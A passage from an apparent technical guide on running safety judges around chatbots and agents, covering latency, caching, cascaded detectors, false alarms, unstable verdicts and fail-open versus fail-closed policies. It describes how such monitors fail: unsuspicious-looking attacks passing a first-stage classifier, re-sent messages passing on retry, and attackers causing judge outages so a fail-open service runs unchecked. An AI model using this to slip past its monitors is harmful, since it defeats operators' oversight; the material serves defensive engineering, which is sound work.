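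If the judge takes 300 ms and the model takes 500 ms to produce its first token, the user waits 800 ms with a blocking check and 500 ms with a concurrent one. A concurrent judge adds delay only when it takes longer than the first token, and then it adds only the difference. OpenAI reports a median latency of 1,538 ms for GPT-4.1 mini, the default judge in its Guardrails library. With a first token after 500 ms, that judge would add 1,538 ms as a blocking check and 1,038 ms as a concurrent one.

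The software also has to hold back the target model's actions until the verdict arrives. If the refund bot can issue a payment after 200 ms, a verdict at 300 ms comes too late, even though the customer hasn't seen any text. An agent that makes many tool calls therefore benefits less from a concurrent check than a chatbot that only writes.

Concurrent checks also use some extra compute, because the target model starts replies that the software then discards, but this matters little if few messages are blocked. It is a bigger problem if the judge and the target model share processors and slow each other down. Even Alfano and colleagues' small probe noticeably delayed the first token on a busy system.

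### Why checking the finished reply costs most

A judge that reads the complete reply can't start until the target model has finished writing it, and the user sees nothing in the meantime. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names this delay as the main drawback of filtering finished replies, although such filters catch many attacks that prompt filters miss.

The table shows how long the user waits for the first text, depending on where a 300 ms judge is placed. The times are calculated for a model that produces its first token after 500 ms and generates a 300-token reply at 60 tokens a second.

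| Check | First text after | What the user can see before an alarm |
|---|---:|---|
| None | 0.5 s | Everything |
| User's message, blocking | 0.8 s | Nothing, if the message raises the alarm |
| User's message, concurrent | 0.5 s | Nothing, if the message raises the alarm |
| Reply, every 40 tokens, text held | 1.5 s | Earlier parts that passed |
| Reply, every 40 tokens, text shown at once | 0.5 s | Earlier parts and up to about 58 more tokens |
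| Finished reply, blocking | 5.8 s | Nothing |
| Finished reply, in the background | 0.5 s | Everything |

The blocking check on the finished reply delays the first text by 5.3 seconds. The judge takes only 0.3 seconds of that and the rest is spent waiting for the reply to finish, so a faster judge would barely help. The user has the whole reply after about 5.8 seconds instead of 5.5, so this check suits tasks where nobody reads the reply as it is generated, such as drafting an email in the background.

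Streaming checks examine the reply in parts while the target model is still writing. If the software holds each part until it passes, the user waits about 1.5 seconds for the first 40 tokens to be written and checked. After that, the judge can check one part while the target model writes the next. If the software shows text immediately, the checks add no wait, but the user may see 40 harmful tokens and another 18 that arrive during the check.

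A streaming judge has to decide before it has seen the whole reply. The opening may look harmless because the forbidden detail comes later, or alarming because the warning comes later. The judge also needs eight calls for this reply instead of one, and a false alarm stops the answer to an honest user partway through.

THRD's response evaluator runs in the background, so it can't withhold the reply it evaluates. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) defend this choice in *THRD* by arguing that one partly helpful reply rarely completes an attack. That is reasonable for attacks that escalate gradually, but not for a refund bot that sends a payment with its reply.

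Waiting to check a finished reply adds much less delay when replies are short. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* describes a company-information chatbot whose average response took 0.91 seconds without guards and 1.29 seconds with safety checks on both the input and the output. Users lose little by waiting that long for a complete answer. If a chatbot writes long explanations, they would wait much longer to see the first words.

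### How delay grows with the conversation

A judge that rereads the full history has more to read at every turn. Suppose each turn adds 300 tokens. The judge reads 300 tokens at the first turn, 600 at the second and 6,000 at the twentieth. Over 20 turns it reads

300 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 300 × 210 = 63,000 tokens.

Caching can reduce this to 6,000. In most chat models, the internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the next input starts with exactly the same text, the software can reuse the stored results and process only the new text. The judge's instructions should therefore come first, then the history in its original order, and the newest message last.

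The user's wait depends on the current turn rather than on total compute. At 10,000 tokens a second, reading at turn 20 takes 600 ms without caching (6,000 tokens) and about 30 ms with it (300 new tokens). The 30 ms estimate is slightly too low because the model still has to compare the new tokens with all the old ones. This takes 300 × 6,000, or 1.8 million, comparisons per layer, compared with 36 million for rereading everything.

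A sliding window works badly with this kind of caching. When the oldest turn drops out, everything after the instructions shifts, so the software can't reuse the stored results for that text. A five-turn window without caching reads 27,000 tokens over the same 20 turns, more than four times as many as full-history judging with caching. If their judge supports caching, operators who use a window only to save time may be giving up evidence without reducing the delay. The stored results do take up memory, and a provider may delete them if the customer pauses for too long, in which case the next message triggers a full reread.

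The software can also process the previous reply for the judge while the user is reading it. When the next message arrives, the only delay left is the time the judge takes to process that message and write its verdict.

Guards with a running memory should avoid this growth, but their delay can still grow if the code reprocesses earlier turns. Mishra and colleagues timed their three risk signals on an Apple processor. Calculating the signals for a new turn took 73 ms in a conversation of 8 turns, 407 ms at 32 turns and 1,743 ms at 128. The delay grew about 24 times as long over a 16-fold increase in turns, because the code recalculates the signals over the whole conversation each time. Their learned scorer, which combines the signals, took only 2.1 ms for all 128 turns.

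Most of the growth in delay looks avoidable, because the vector for the user's stated purpose doesn't change, the refusal trend needs only the last six turns, and the record of disclosures needs only the newest reply. An implementation that stored these results could keep the delay much closer to constant. Until someone builds and times one, the measured figures are the better guide.

### What developers have measured

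The table lists the main measurements. "Added" means the extra time compared with the same system without the guard. The other figures are the guard's own running time.

| Measured by | Guard | Time | Conditions |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Albrethsen and colleagues | DeepContext | 19 ms a turn | A100 or T4 graphics processor |
| Albrethsen and colleagues | Llama Guard 4 12B | 43 ms a turn | A100 |
| Albrethsen and colleagues | Qwen3Guard 8B | 64 ms a turn | A100 |
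| Albrethsen and colleagues | Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 125 ms a turn | A100 |
| Albrethsen and colleagues | GPT-5 nano | 317 ms a turn | Cloud service, including network time |
| Mishra and colleagues | Three risk signals | 73–1,743 ms a turn | Apple processor, 8 to 128 turns |
| Mishra and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 1B | 84 ms a transcript | 8 user turns, five timed runs |
| Alfano and colleagues | Small probe | 97 ms added to first token | Shared processors, median |
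| Liu and colleagues | TrajGuard | 190 ms added per reply | Vicuna 7B, up to 128 tokens |
| NVIDIA | Input and output safety checks | 380 ms added | Llama 3.1 70B as target model |
| NVIDIA | Same, plus jailbreak and topic checks | 530 ms added | Llama 3.1 70B as target model |
| Islam and colleagues | LR-Guard, full output | 505 ms a prompt | H100, one prompt at a time |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 mini | 1,538 ms a call | Median for the complete answer |
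| Ma and colleagues | THRD with Qwen2.5-7B | 15.2 s a turn | One RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card |
| Ma and colleagues | THRD with Llama 3 8B | 22.2 s a turn | One RTX 4090 |

These figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different processors, cover different amounts of text (a prompt, a turn or an eight-turn transcript), and only sometimes include network time. The tests on local machines mostly seem to have handled one request at a time, so they leave out the queues an operator would face at busy hours. Most of the models are well behind those of late 2026, which may run faster on new hardware or slower if they reason for longer.

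Comparisons within one paper are more reliable but still need care. Albrethsen and colleagues list Granite Guardian's delay as 125 ms in their table but 1,430 ms in their discussion, where they call the model unusable for live chat. DeepContext is about 7 times as fast by the first figure and 75 times by the second. The results are also averages over mostly short conversations, so they don't show how much the gap widens at turn 40.

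DeepContext took 19 ms on both an A100 and a T4, a much weaker processor, which suggests that fixed overheads, not computation, determine the delay. On a CPU it took 474 ms, which would still add no noticeable wait if it ran while the main model took 500 ms to produce its first token.

In NVIDIA's test, the input and output safety checks added 0.38 seconds, a jailbreak detector another 0.07, and a topic check another 0.08, for a total of about half a second. The AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page attributes all of that delay to the first layer, which contradicts the page's own measurements. Detection of policy violations rose from 75% to about 99%. Only about a tenth of the 215 test interactions had more than one turn, so the test provides little evidence about long histories.

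THRD's delay comes mostly from its history analyser, which took 9.6 seconds with Qwen and 17.2 with Llama. The turn-level assessor took 3.7 and 3.3 seconds, and the response evaluator 1.9 and 1.7. Ma and colleagues suspect that the analyser was slower with Llama because Llama's replies were longer, so there was more text to process. Processing the extra text probably can't explain the whole gap of more than 7 seconds in conversations this short, so Llama may also have written longer analyses.

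The totals of 15.2 seconds with Qwen and 22.2 with Llama include all three calls, but the response evaluator runs after the user has the reply. The wait before the reply is therefore about 13.3 seconds with Qwen and 20.5 with Llama. Running the other two calls in parallel would cut that wait to the time the analyser takes, which is 9.6 seconds with Qwen and 17.2 with Llama.

Running the analyser while the user reads the reply and types may save more time. This could work because, in THRD's published formula, each turn uses the history verdict from the previous turn. The user would then wait only the assessor's 3 to 4 seconds, unless they answered before the analyser had finished. Ma and colleagues suggest compressing the history or merging the assessor and the analyser into one call, but they haven't tested either.

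### Writing less

The easiest way to reduce the delay is to ask the judge for a verdict without an explanation. In OpenAI's tests, this cut the delay by 40% on average, and by 18% to 67% depending on the model, while detection stayed about the same. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its published medians come from runs with or without explanations, so an operator can't assume that leaving them out would take 40% off the 1,538 ms.

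A model may still reason before it answers even when the explanation is turned off. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini took a median of 7.4 and 7.1 seconds, compared with 3.0 for GPT-4.1, probably because they generate hidden reasoning first. The extra time didn't make their verdicts better than GPT-4.1's, which were the best in OpenAI's benchmark. GPT-4.1 takes about twice as long as GPT-4.1 mini, but many operators would accept the extra 1.5 seconds for better detection, or run the check concurrently to hide some of the delay.

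### Reasoning without writing it out

Written reasoning can improve difficult verdicts, so several groups have trained guards to do similar work in their internal activations, which is called latent reasoning. LR-Guard learned it from ARBITER, the older guard with the 9,360 ms delay. ARBITER writes the strongest argument that a prompt is harmless, then the strongest argument that it is harmful, and compares the two.

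LR-Guard replaces those three texts with 32 learned placeholder tokens after the prompt: eight for the harmless reading, eight for the harmful one and sixteen for the comparison. Training makes the activations at each group of placeholders resemble ARBITER's activations for the corresponding text. Because the placeholders are part of the input, the model can process them together with the prompt in one pass, and it generates no text before its verdict.

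This cut the delay for the full structured answer from 9,821 to 505 ms, a factor of 19, and for the verdict alone from 9,360 to 70 ms, a factor of 133. Accuracy hardly changed. On WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, LR-Guard's F1 was 0.889 and ARBITER's 0.891. LR-Guard did slightly better than ARBITER in six of the nine combinations of training and test data.

Islam and colleagues also checked whether the placeholders affect the verdict by replacing the activations at those positions with activations from another prompt. When the other prompt had the opposite label, the guard generally became less confident in the correct answer, so the placeholders carry information that it uses.

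When a customer complains, an operator can still get an explanation from a second component, which reconstructs ARBITER-style reasoning from the stored activations. This brings the total to 2.8 seconds, but the component can run after the verdict without delaying anyone. It learned to reproduce ARBITER's texts, so even a fluent explanation may not reflect LR-Guard's actual reasons.

Other latent-reasoning guards have smaller reported speedups, running 8.9 to 12.9 times as fast as versions of the same guards that write out their reasoning. CoLaGuard 8B took 342 ms on an H100, and the 4-billion-parameter LPG took 748 ms on an A100. Islam and colleagues attribute LR-Guard's advantage to processing its placeholders together, whereas the other guards compute their hidden steps one after another. The factor of 133 also depends on how slow ARBITER is, and Islam and colleagues warn against comparing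 absolute times across different hardware and batch sizes.

The tests used single prompts. A judge of whole conversations would have more to read, and it is unclear whether 32 placeholders are enough for it to work out how a request relates to something the bot said ten turns earlier. Latent reasoning removes most of the writing time, so reading would account for more of the delay in a long conversation, and caching would matter more than it does for a judge that spends 9 seconds writing.

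### Calling the judge only on suspicion

A cascade can also reduce the delay, because most turns never reach the slower judge. TrajGuard works this way within a single reply. As the target model writes each token, TrajGuard compares the model's activations in eight layers with typical activations for harmless and harmful instructions, then smooths the resulting score over several tokens. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses the reply and sends the prompt and the text so far to a judge.

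The target model itself acts as the judge. If it finds nothing harmful, the software resets the score and the reply continues. Otherwise, the reply ends there.

Liu and colleagues compared the complete system with two reduced versions on Vicuna 7B, an old open model.

| Version | Added delay per reply | Increase in false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detector alone | 0.8 ms | 18.4 points |
| Judge every 40 tokens | 750.2 ms | 1.0 point |
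| Detector calls judge | 189.9 ms | 1.0 point |

Calling the judge only when the detector flagged something suspicious added three-quarters less delay than calling it every 40 tokens, at the same false alarm rate. The detector alone adds almost no delay but stops far too many honest users. The comparison doesn't include attack success rates, and calling the judge every 40 tokens may stop attacks that the detector misses.

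The average delay is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, TrajGuard adds 5.2 ms per token, which would be 666 ms for a 128-token reply. The 190 ms average matches that rate only if the average reply had about 37 tokens. The delay would be more than 190 ms for a chatbot that writes long answers.

Harmless questions that look dangerous are delayed more often than ordinary requests. The detector called the judge an average of 0.47 times per request in a set of such questions, compared with 0.06 times per ordinary request. A nurse who asks about overdoses would therefore wait for the judge far more often than someone who asks for a recipe.

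TrajGuard, which needs access to the target model's activations, typically stopped attacks 18 to 33 tokens into the reply. The software would have to hold back at least that much text to prevent the user from seeing any of the reply. Most of the tests used single-message attacks, but they also included the multi-turn ActorAttack, whose success rate on Vicuna fell from 85% to 7%.

The main danger of this approach is an attack that doesn't look suspicious. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade for single prompts in which a simple word-based classifier sends uncertain cases to a neural network. The classifier settled 80% of prompts from familiar sources with high accuracy. But it labeled 72% of attacks from unfamiliar sources as safe with high confidence, so they never reached the neural network.

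Lowering the threshold for suspicion helps catch attacks that the first stage scores as slightly suspicious, but not those it scores as clearly safe. The final message of a multi-turn attack often scores as clearly safe, so the first stage needs some access to the conversation history, for example through a running memory like DeepContext's or a probe on the target model.

### Slow turns

An average can hide the long waits that users notice. Suppose a first stage takes 20 ms and sends 5% of turns to a judge that takes another 1,500 ms. The average delay is 20 + 0.05 × 1,500 = 95 ms, but 95% of turns are delayed by 20 ms and the other 5% by 1,520 ms.

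Some calls to a judge that reads every turn are also slow. OpenAI reports both the median delay and the 95th percentile, which one call in 20 exceeds.

| Judge | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.5 s | 2.1 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.0 s | 4.2 s |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.1 s | 11.6 s |
| GPT-5 | 7.4 s | 12.2 s |

The judges with long median delays also vary more, possibly because the amount of hidden reasoning differs from case to case. For GPT-5, the 95th percentile is 66% above the median, compared with 36% for GPT-4.1 mini. If slow calls are independent, 64% of twenty-turn conversations contain at least one call above the 95th percentile.

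A concurrent check adds delay only when the judge takes longer than the main model's first token. Suppose a judge takes 300 ms on 95% of turns and 2,000 ms on the rest, while the first token always takes 500 ms. A blocking check would add 385 ms on average. A concurrent check would add nothing on most turns and 1,500 ms on the slow ones, an average of 75 ms. An operator who looked only at medians would conclude that the concurrent check adds no delay.

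Running several judges in parallel makes slow turns more common, because the software has to wait for the last verdict. With three judges that are each slow on 5% of turns, independently of one another, about 14% of turns are slow. If one alarm is enough to block a message, the software can stop waiting at the first alarm. But a harmless message has to pass all three judges, so honest users always wait for the slowest one.

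Some users get slow turns repeatedly. With Mishra and colleagues' current code, someone at turn 128 waits about 1.7 seconds for the risk signals, and the next turn will be no faster. Operators should measure delay by conversation length and at busy hours, as well as across all turns. A time limit would cap the longest waits, but when a check reaches the limit, the software has to let the message through or block it without a verdict.

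## Reliability: false alarms, unstable verdicts and failed calls

A judge can make a service worse by stopping honest users, giving different verdicts on the same conversation, or giving no verdict. When attacks are rare, false alarms are the biggest problem, because even if the judge is fairly accurate, most of the users it flags are honest.

### How false alarms add up over a conversation

A judge that runs at every turn has a new chance to make a mistake each time. If it wrongly flags a harmless turn with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n turns is

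1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless 20-turn conversation is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To keep that chance at 1%, the judge could flag only about one harmless turn in 2,000.

Real errors aren't independent, so the error rate per turn doesn't show how many users are affected. Across 100 harmless chats of 20 turns each, a 1% error rate means about 20 false alarms, which could affect 20 users or just one. Judging the full history each turn probably makes false alarms cluster, because whatever caused the first may still be in the transcript at the next turn. If each alarm blocks only one message, clustering makes the service nearly useless for a few people. If the first alarm ends the chat, as with THRD's permanent refusal, clustering limits the damage because fewer users get an alarm.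 Operators should therefore also count false alarms per conversation.

### When attacks are rare

DeepContext caught 83% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 3.5% of harmless conversations on Albrethsen and colleagues' benchmark, where about one conversation in five was an attack. About 174 of its 203 flags were correct, a precision of 0.86.

If only one chat in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rates would give 83 correct flags and about 3,497 false ones among 100,000 chats. Precision would fall to about 2% (83 ÷ 3,580), with 42 honest users flagged for every attacker flagged. If one chat in 100 were an attack, precision would be 19%.

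If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half the flags to be correct. A test with 800 harmless conversations is too small to show this, because even if a guard flagged none of them, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.37%. An operator would need about 3,600 harmless conversations without a false alarm to be reasonably confident of a rate of 0.08%.

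### Responses short of ending the chat

At these odds, ending every flagged chat makes sense only if an attack does more than 42 times as much harm as wrongly ending an honest chat. That could be true of biological weapons. For the shop, which loses $120 to a successful refund attack, it would be true only if turning away an honest customer cost less than about $3.

A milder response changes this calculation because it disrupts honest users less. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest reducing the target model's privileges as the risk score rises, cutting off its access to sensitive databases, or asking a person to confirm an action. They haven't tested this, but it suits the refund bot. The bot could keep answering questions while a supervisor approves any payment, which would delay honest customers' refunds but keep attackers from getting any money.

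A second check can also reduce false alarms. Suppose a stronger judge rereads the 3,580 flagged chats, catches 90% of the attacks among them and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. About 75 attacks and 175 harmless chats would remain flagged, raising precision to 30%. At five minutes per chat, human review would take 21 hours instead of 298. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because conversations the first judge misclassified are likely to be hard for the second too.

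Arize's *Designing Realtime Guardrails*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, uses 13 sample messages to a support assistant to illustrate the benefit of sending only ambiguous messages to a language model judge. A strict keyword filter stopped the attacks but also blocked customers whose questions resembled attacks, such as "Can you ignore the duplicate charge and just process one?" A lenient filter let those customers through but missed a subtler attack. Adding the judge let the customers through and caught the attack. Thirteen messages are too few to establish error rates.

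Guard libraries support such responses, though the operator may have to set them up. According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a flag blocks the message by default, but the operator can turn this off and write code to handle the flag differently. Guardrails AI, another library, can correct a faulty reply with a fixed rule, check it again and, if it still fails, ask the model for a new reply.

Outright blocking can also keep correct information from the people who need it. In the forum post *Azure OpenAI content filter 400 errors*, an operator describes a bot that answers questions about vaccine safety. The filter allowed general questions but blocked users who asked whether a rumour about autism was true, so the bot could not correct it. A cautious reply would have served those users better than an error. The example comes from only one operator's account.

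### Does a judge agree with itself?

The best evidence on how consistently models judge whole conversations comes from mental health research. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had four models judge 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at different levels of suicide risk. Each judge rated five aspects of the chatbot's safety and repeated the whole task five times. Agreement between runs was 0.92 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

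A consistent judge can still be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.97 for agreement with itself but found only 77% of the behaviours that clinicians rated as potentially very harmful. GPT-5.2 was less consistent, at 0.93, but found 85%. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives a more extreme example from general-purpose judging. The small model Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of 14 judges that compared pairs of answers, yet it changed 19% to 37% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

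Guard models that reason before answering also vary a little in their verdicts between runs. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found that regenerating the reasoning changed the verdict on about 5% of inputs, and *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reported 2.5% for text. A classifier that returns a label directly avoids this source of variation. In Na's tests, it was also about as accurate as the reasoning guard and kept more of its recall at a strict false alarm limit. The reasoning guard's confidence tended to be close to 0 or 1, which left few useful thresholds.

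A judge's verdict on the same input can change even when operators fix the model version and set the temperature (how randomly the model chooses its words) to zero, as they often do to make verdicts repeatable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on identical inputs with these settings. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Ayyagari suspects the cause is small rounding differences when cloud servers process requests together, but didn't test this.

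These judges were choosing the better of two answers, which may be less stable than deciding whether a conversation is dangerous. The pattern still matters for guards because the changes were concentrated in close cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts overall but about 40% on items where its verdict ever changed, so it must have been completely stable on roughly 88% of items. Similarly, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge of chemistry answers changed about 3% of its verdicts over five passes, all on items where its average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold.

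An overall score can hide this instability. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran GPT-4.1 as a judge without changing anything. The total score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. A guard could likewise get the same recall on every test run while treating individual users differently each time.

Unstable verdicts do more harm when a judge checks a conversation after every turn than when it checks only once, because one alarm can be enough to stop the conversation. If a judge flags a borderline but honest conversation in 10% of runs, and its verdicts are independent from turn to turn, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten turns is 65%. Attackers can also benefit, because a message that the judge blocked once may pass when sent again.

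Majority voting reduces random variation, but it requires more calls and doesn't correct an error that the judge makes every time. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two small, older OpenAI models on pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality. On average, 11 votes were needed for a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 votes. That is too many for every turn of a chat, but an operator could ask for extra votes only when the score is near the threshold.

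### Do different judges agree?

Different judges agree with each other less than a single judge agrees with itself on repeated runs. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, agreement among the four models was 0.78, about the same as the 0.77 among the clinicians. But *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared three frontier models as judges of mental-health conversations and concluded that none was reliable enough to grade safety alone.

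Newer judges also make errors. In *DailySafe* (2026), which tests models on everyday conversations with images, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the manual safety verdict on 269 of 300 conversations, or 89.7%. Judges can also differ in strictness. On the multi-turn dialogues in *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), which isn't a safety test, three judges agreed on 94.1% of individual decisions, but one gave scores 3 to 4 percentage points higher than the others. An operator who replaces the judge should therefore set the threshold again.

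Percentages like these can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. In one harm category of *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a judge agreed with the others on 84.6% of safety labels, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.02. Two judges that each labelled a random 91% of replies safe would agree about 84% of the time. In live traffic, where attacks are much rarer, two judges could agree on 99.9% of chats without agreeing on any attack.

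### What detailed definitions change

Some disagreement comes from vague instructions. If the shop's policy is only "no unauthorised refunds", one judge might flag a request for a sample approval note and another might not. A more detailed policy could let customers ask about exceptions but forbid the bot from writing an approval note.

Berlin and Swanda (2026) tested this at Cisco in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They replaced one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with long documents that include decision rules, exclusions and worked examples. The harassment document has over 300 lines. Several models then labelled whole conversations from WildChat. The table shows how often each disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on whether anyone in the conversation intended harassment.

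| Model | Disagreements per 1,000, paragraph | Disagreements per 1,000, detailed document |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |

The 57-fold reduction for GPT-5.4 Mini was the largest in the study. The benefit was much smaller for hate speech, where a short definition was already enough for most cases. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model, often reacted to harmful keywords and ignored the exclusions that followed. Across all categories, it was stricter than Opus in 93% of their disagreements. An operator using a small judge model may therefore gain less from a long policy.

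The documents also exclude many borderline cases, such as fiction without a real target. This leaves fewer conversations to flag and makes it easier for the models to agree that a conversation is safe. If only a few conversations in 1,000 count as harassment, one disagreement per 1,000 is still large relative to the number of harassment cases. Berlin and Swanda didn't measure how often a model contradicts itself, but argue that it can't do so more often than two models disagree. This holds for the two models' average rate of self-contradiction if their random errors are independent. With the detailed documents, self-contradiction should therefore be rare in ordinary traffic, though not necessarily in borderline cases.

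Even with a clear policy, a judge's verdict can change with wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models' safety scores change when the same content is paraphrased, especially in smaller models. The judge also reads text written by the attacker, so operators usually mark the conversation as data to assess, not instructions to follow.

### Timeouts, retries and unreadable answers

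A call to the judge can fail because the service is down, the answer takes too long, or the software can't read the answer. In one of Ayyagari's early tests, the software couldn't read about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts. Ayyagari then used a setting that forces the model to choose from a fixed list of labels. Berlin and Swanda report under 1% unreadable answers for frontier models and up to 4.8% for a smaller guard model on some tasks.

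The operator also needs a timeout, the longest the software will wait for a verdict. With a timeout of 2.1 seconds, about 5% of GPT-4.1 mini's calls in OpenAI's benchmark would fail even though the service was working normally. If the software blocked those messages, timeouts would turn away more honest users than many judges' false alarms do. A limit that only one call in 1,000 exceeds would prevent most of these failures, but some users would wait longer.

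Retrying helps with brief, random failures. If 1% of calls fail independently, only 0.01% fail twice in a row. But during an outage the second call will probably fail too, and many retries at once can overload a service that is already failing. Retries also take time. Three attempts, each with a two-second limit, can keep a user waiting for six seconds.

The software should retry only when it has no verdict. If it calls the judge again after a flag and uses the second verdict, a judge that catches a borderline attack 80% of the time would stop that attack only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

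### Failing open or failing closed

If the retries fail, the software must either block the message (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). Suppose the target model and the judge are each available 99.9% of the time and their outages are independent. A service that fails closed needs both models, so it is available 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.8% of the time, and its downtime over a 30-day month doubles from 43 to 86 minutes. If it fails open, downtime stays at 43 minutes, but the chat runs without a judge for about another 43 minutes.

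A backup judge from another provider removes most of this problem. If either judge can work alone and their outages are independent, both are down 0.0001% of the time, and the service is available about 99.9% of the time even if it fails closed. The backup needs its own threshold because it may be stricter or more lenient than the main judge.

Several guard products fail open by default, meaning they let a message through when the check itself fails. OpenAI's Guardrails library then reports no violation, as it would for a safe message. Mend's *error handling* page describes the same default, but the result also records that the check failed, so the operator's software can respond. Both companies call this mode "fail-safe", which an operator could easily mistake for blocking. Their strict modes raise an error instead, which protects the user only if the operator's software then blocks the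 message.

Microsoft's 2024 *Content filtering* documentation describes similar behaviour for Azure OpenAI. If the filter was down or too slow, the request completed without filtering. The response had the usual success code, with an error message in a separate field, so an application that checked only the code would have treated the unfiltered reply as safe. Parloa's guard for customer calls, by contrast, fails closed.

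Failing open suits a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours or products. Few of its messages are attacks, the target model can still refuse, and the operator can have a judge review the unchecked conversations later. Failing closed is better when one missed attack could do serious or irreversible harm, as with weapons information or large payments. It is also safer if attackers might be able to make the judge fail, because a system that fails open would let them choose when the chat runs without it.

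The policy can differ between parts of the same service. If the judge is down, the refund bot can still explain how refunds work but hold all payments until a check succeeds. Either an error message or an unchecked reply could harm someone in distress, so a mental-health service should have a prepared message with crisis contacts and a way to reach a person.

Whichever policy they choose, operators should record every failed check and set an alert for a rise in the failure rate. A service that fails open looks normal to users during an outage, so nobody is likely to report it. Regularly sending a test conversation that the judge should flag can also reveal a check that has stopped working without producing errors.
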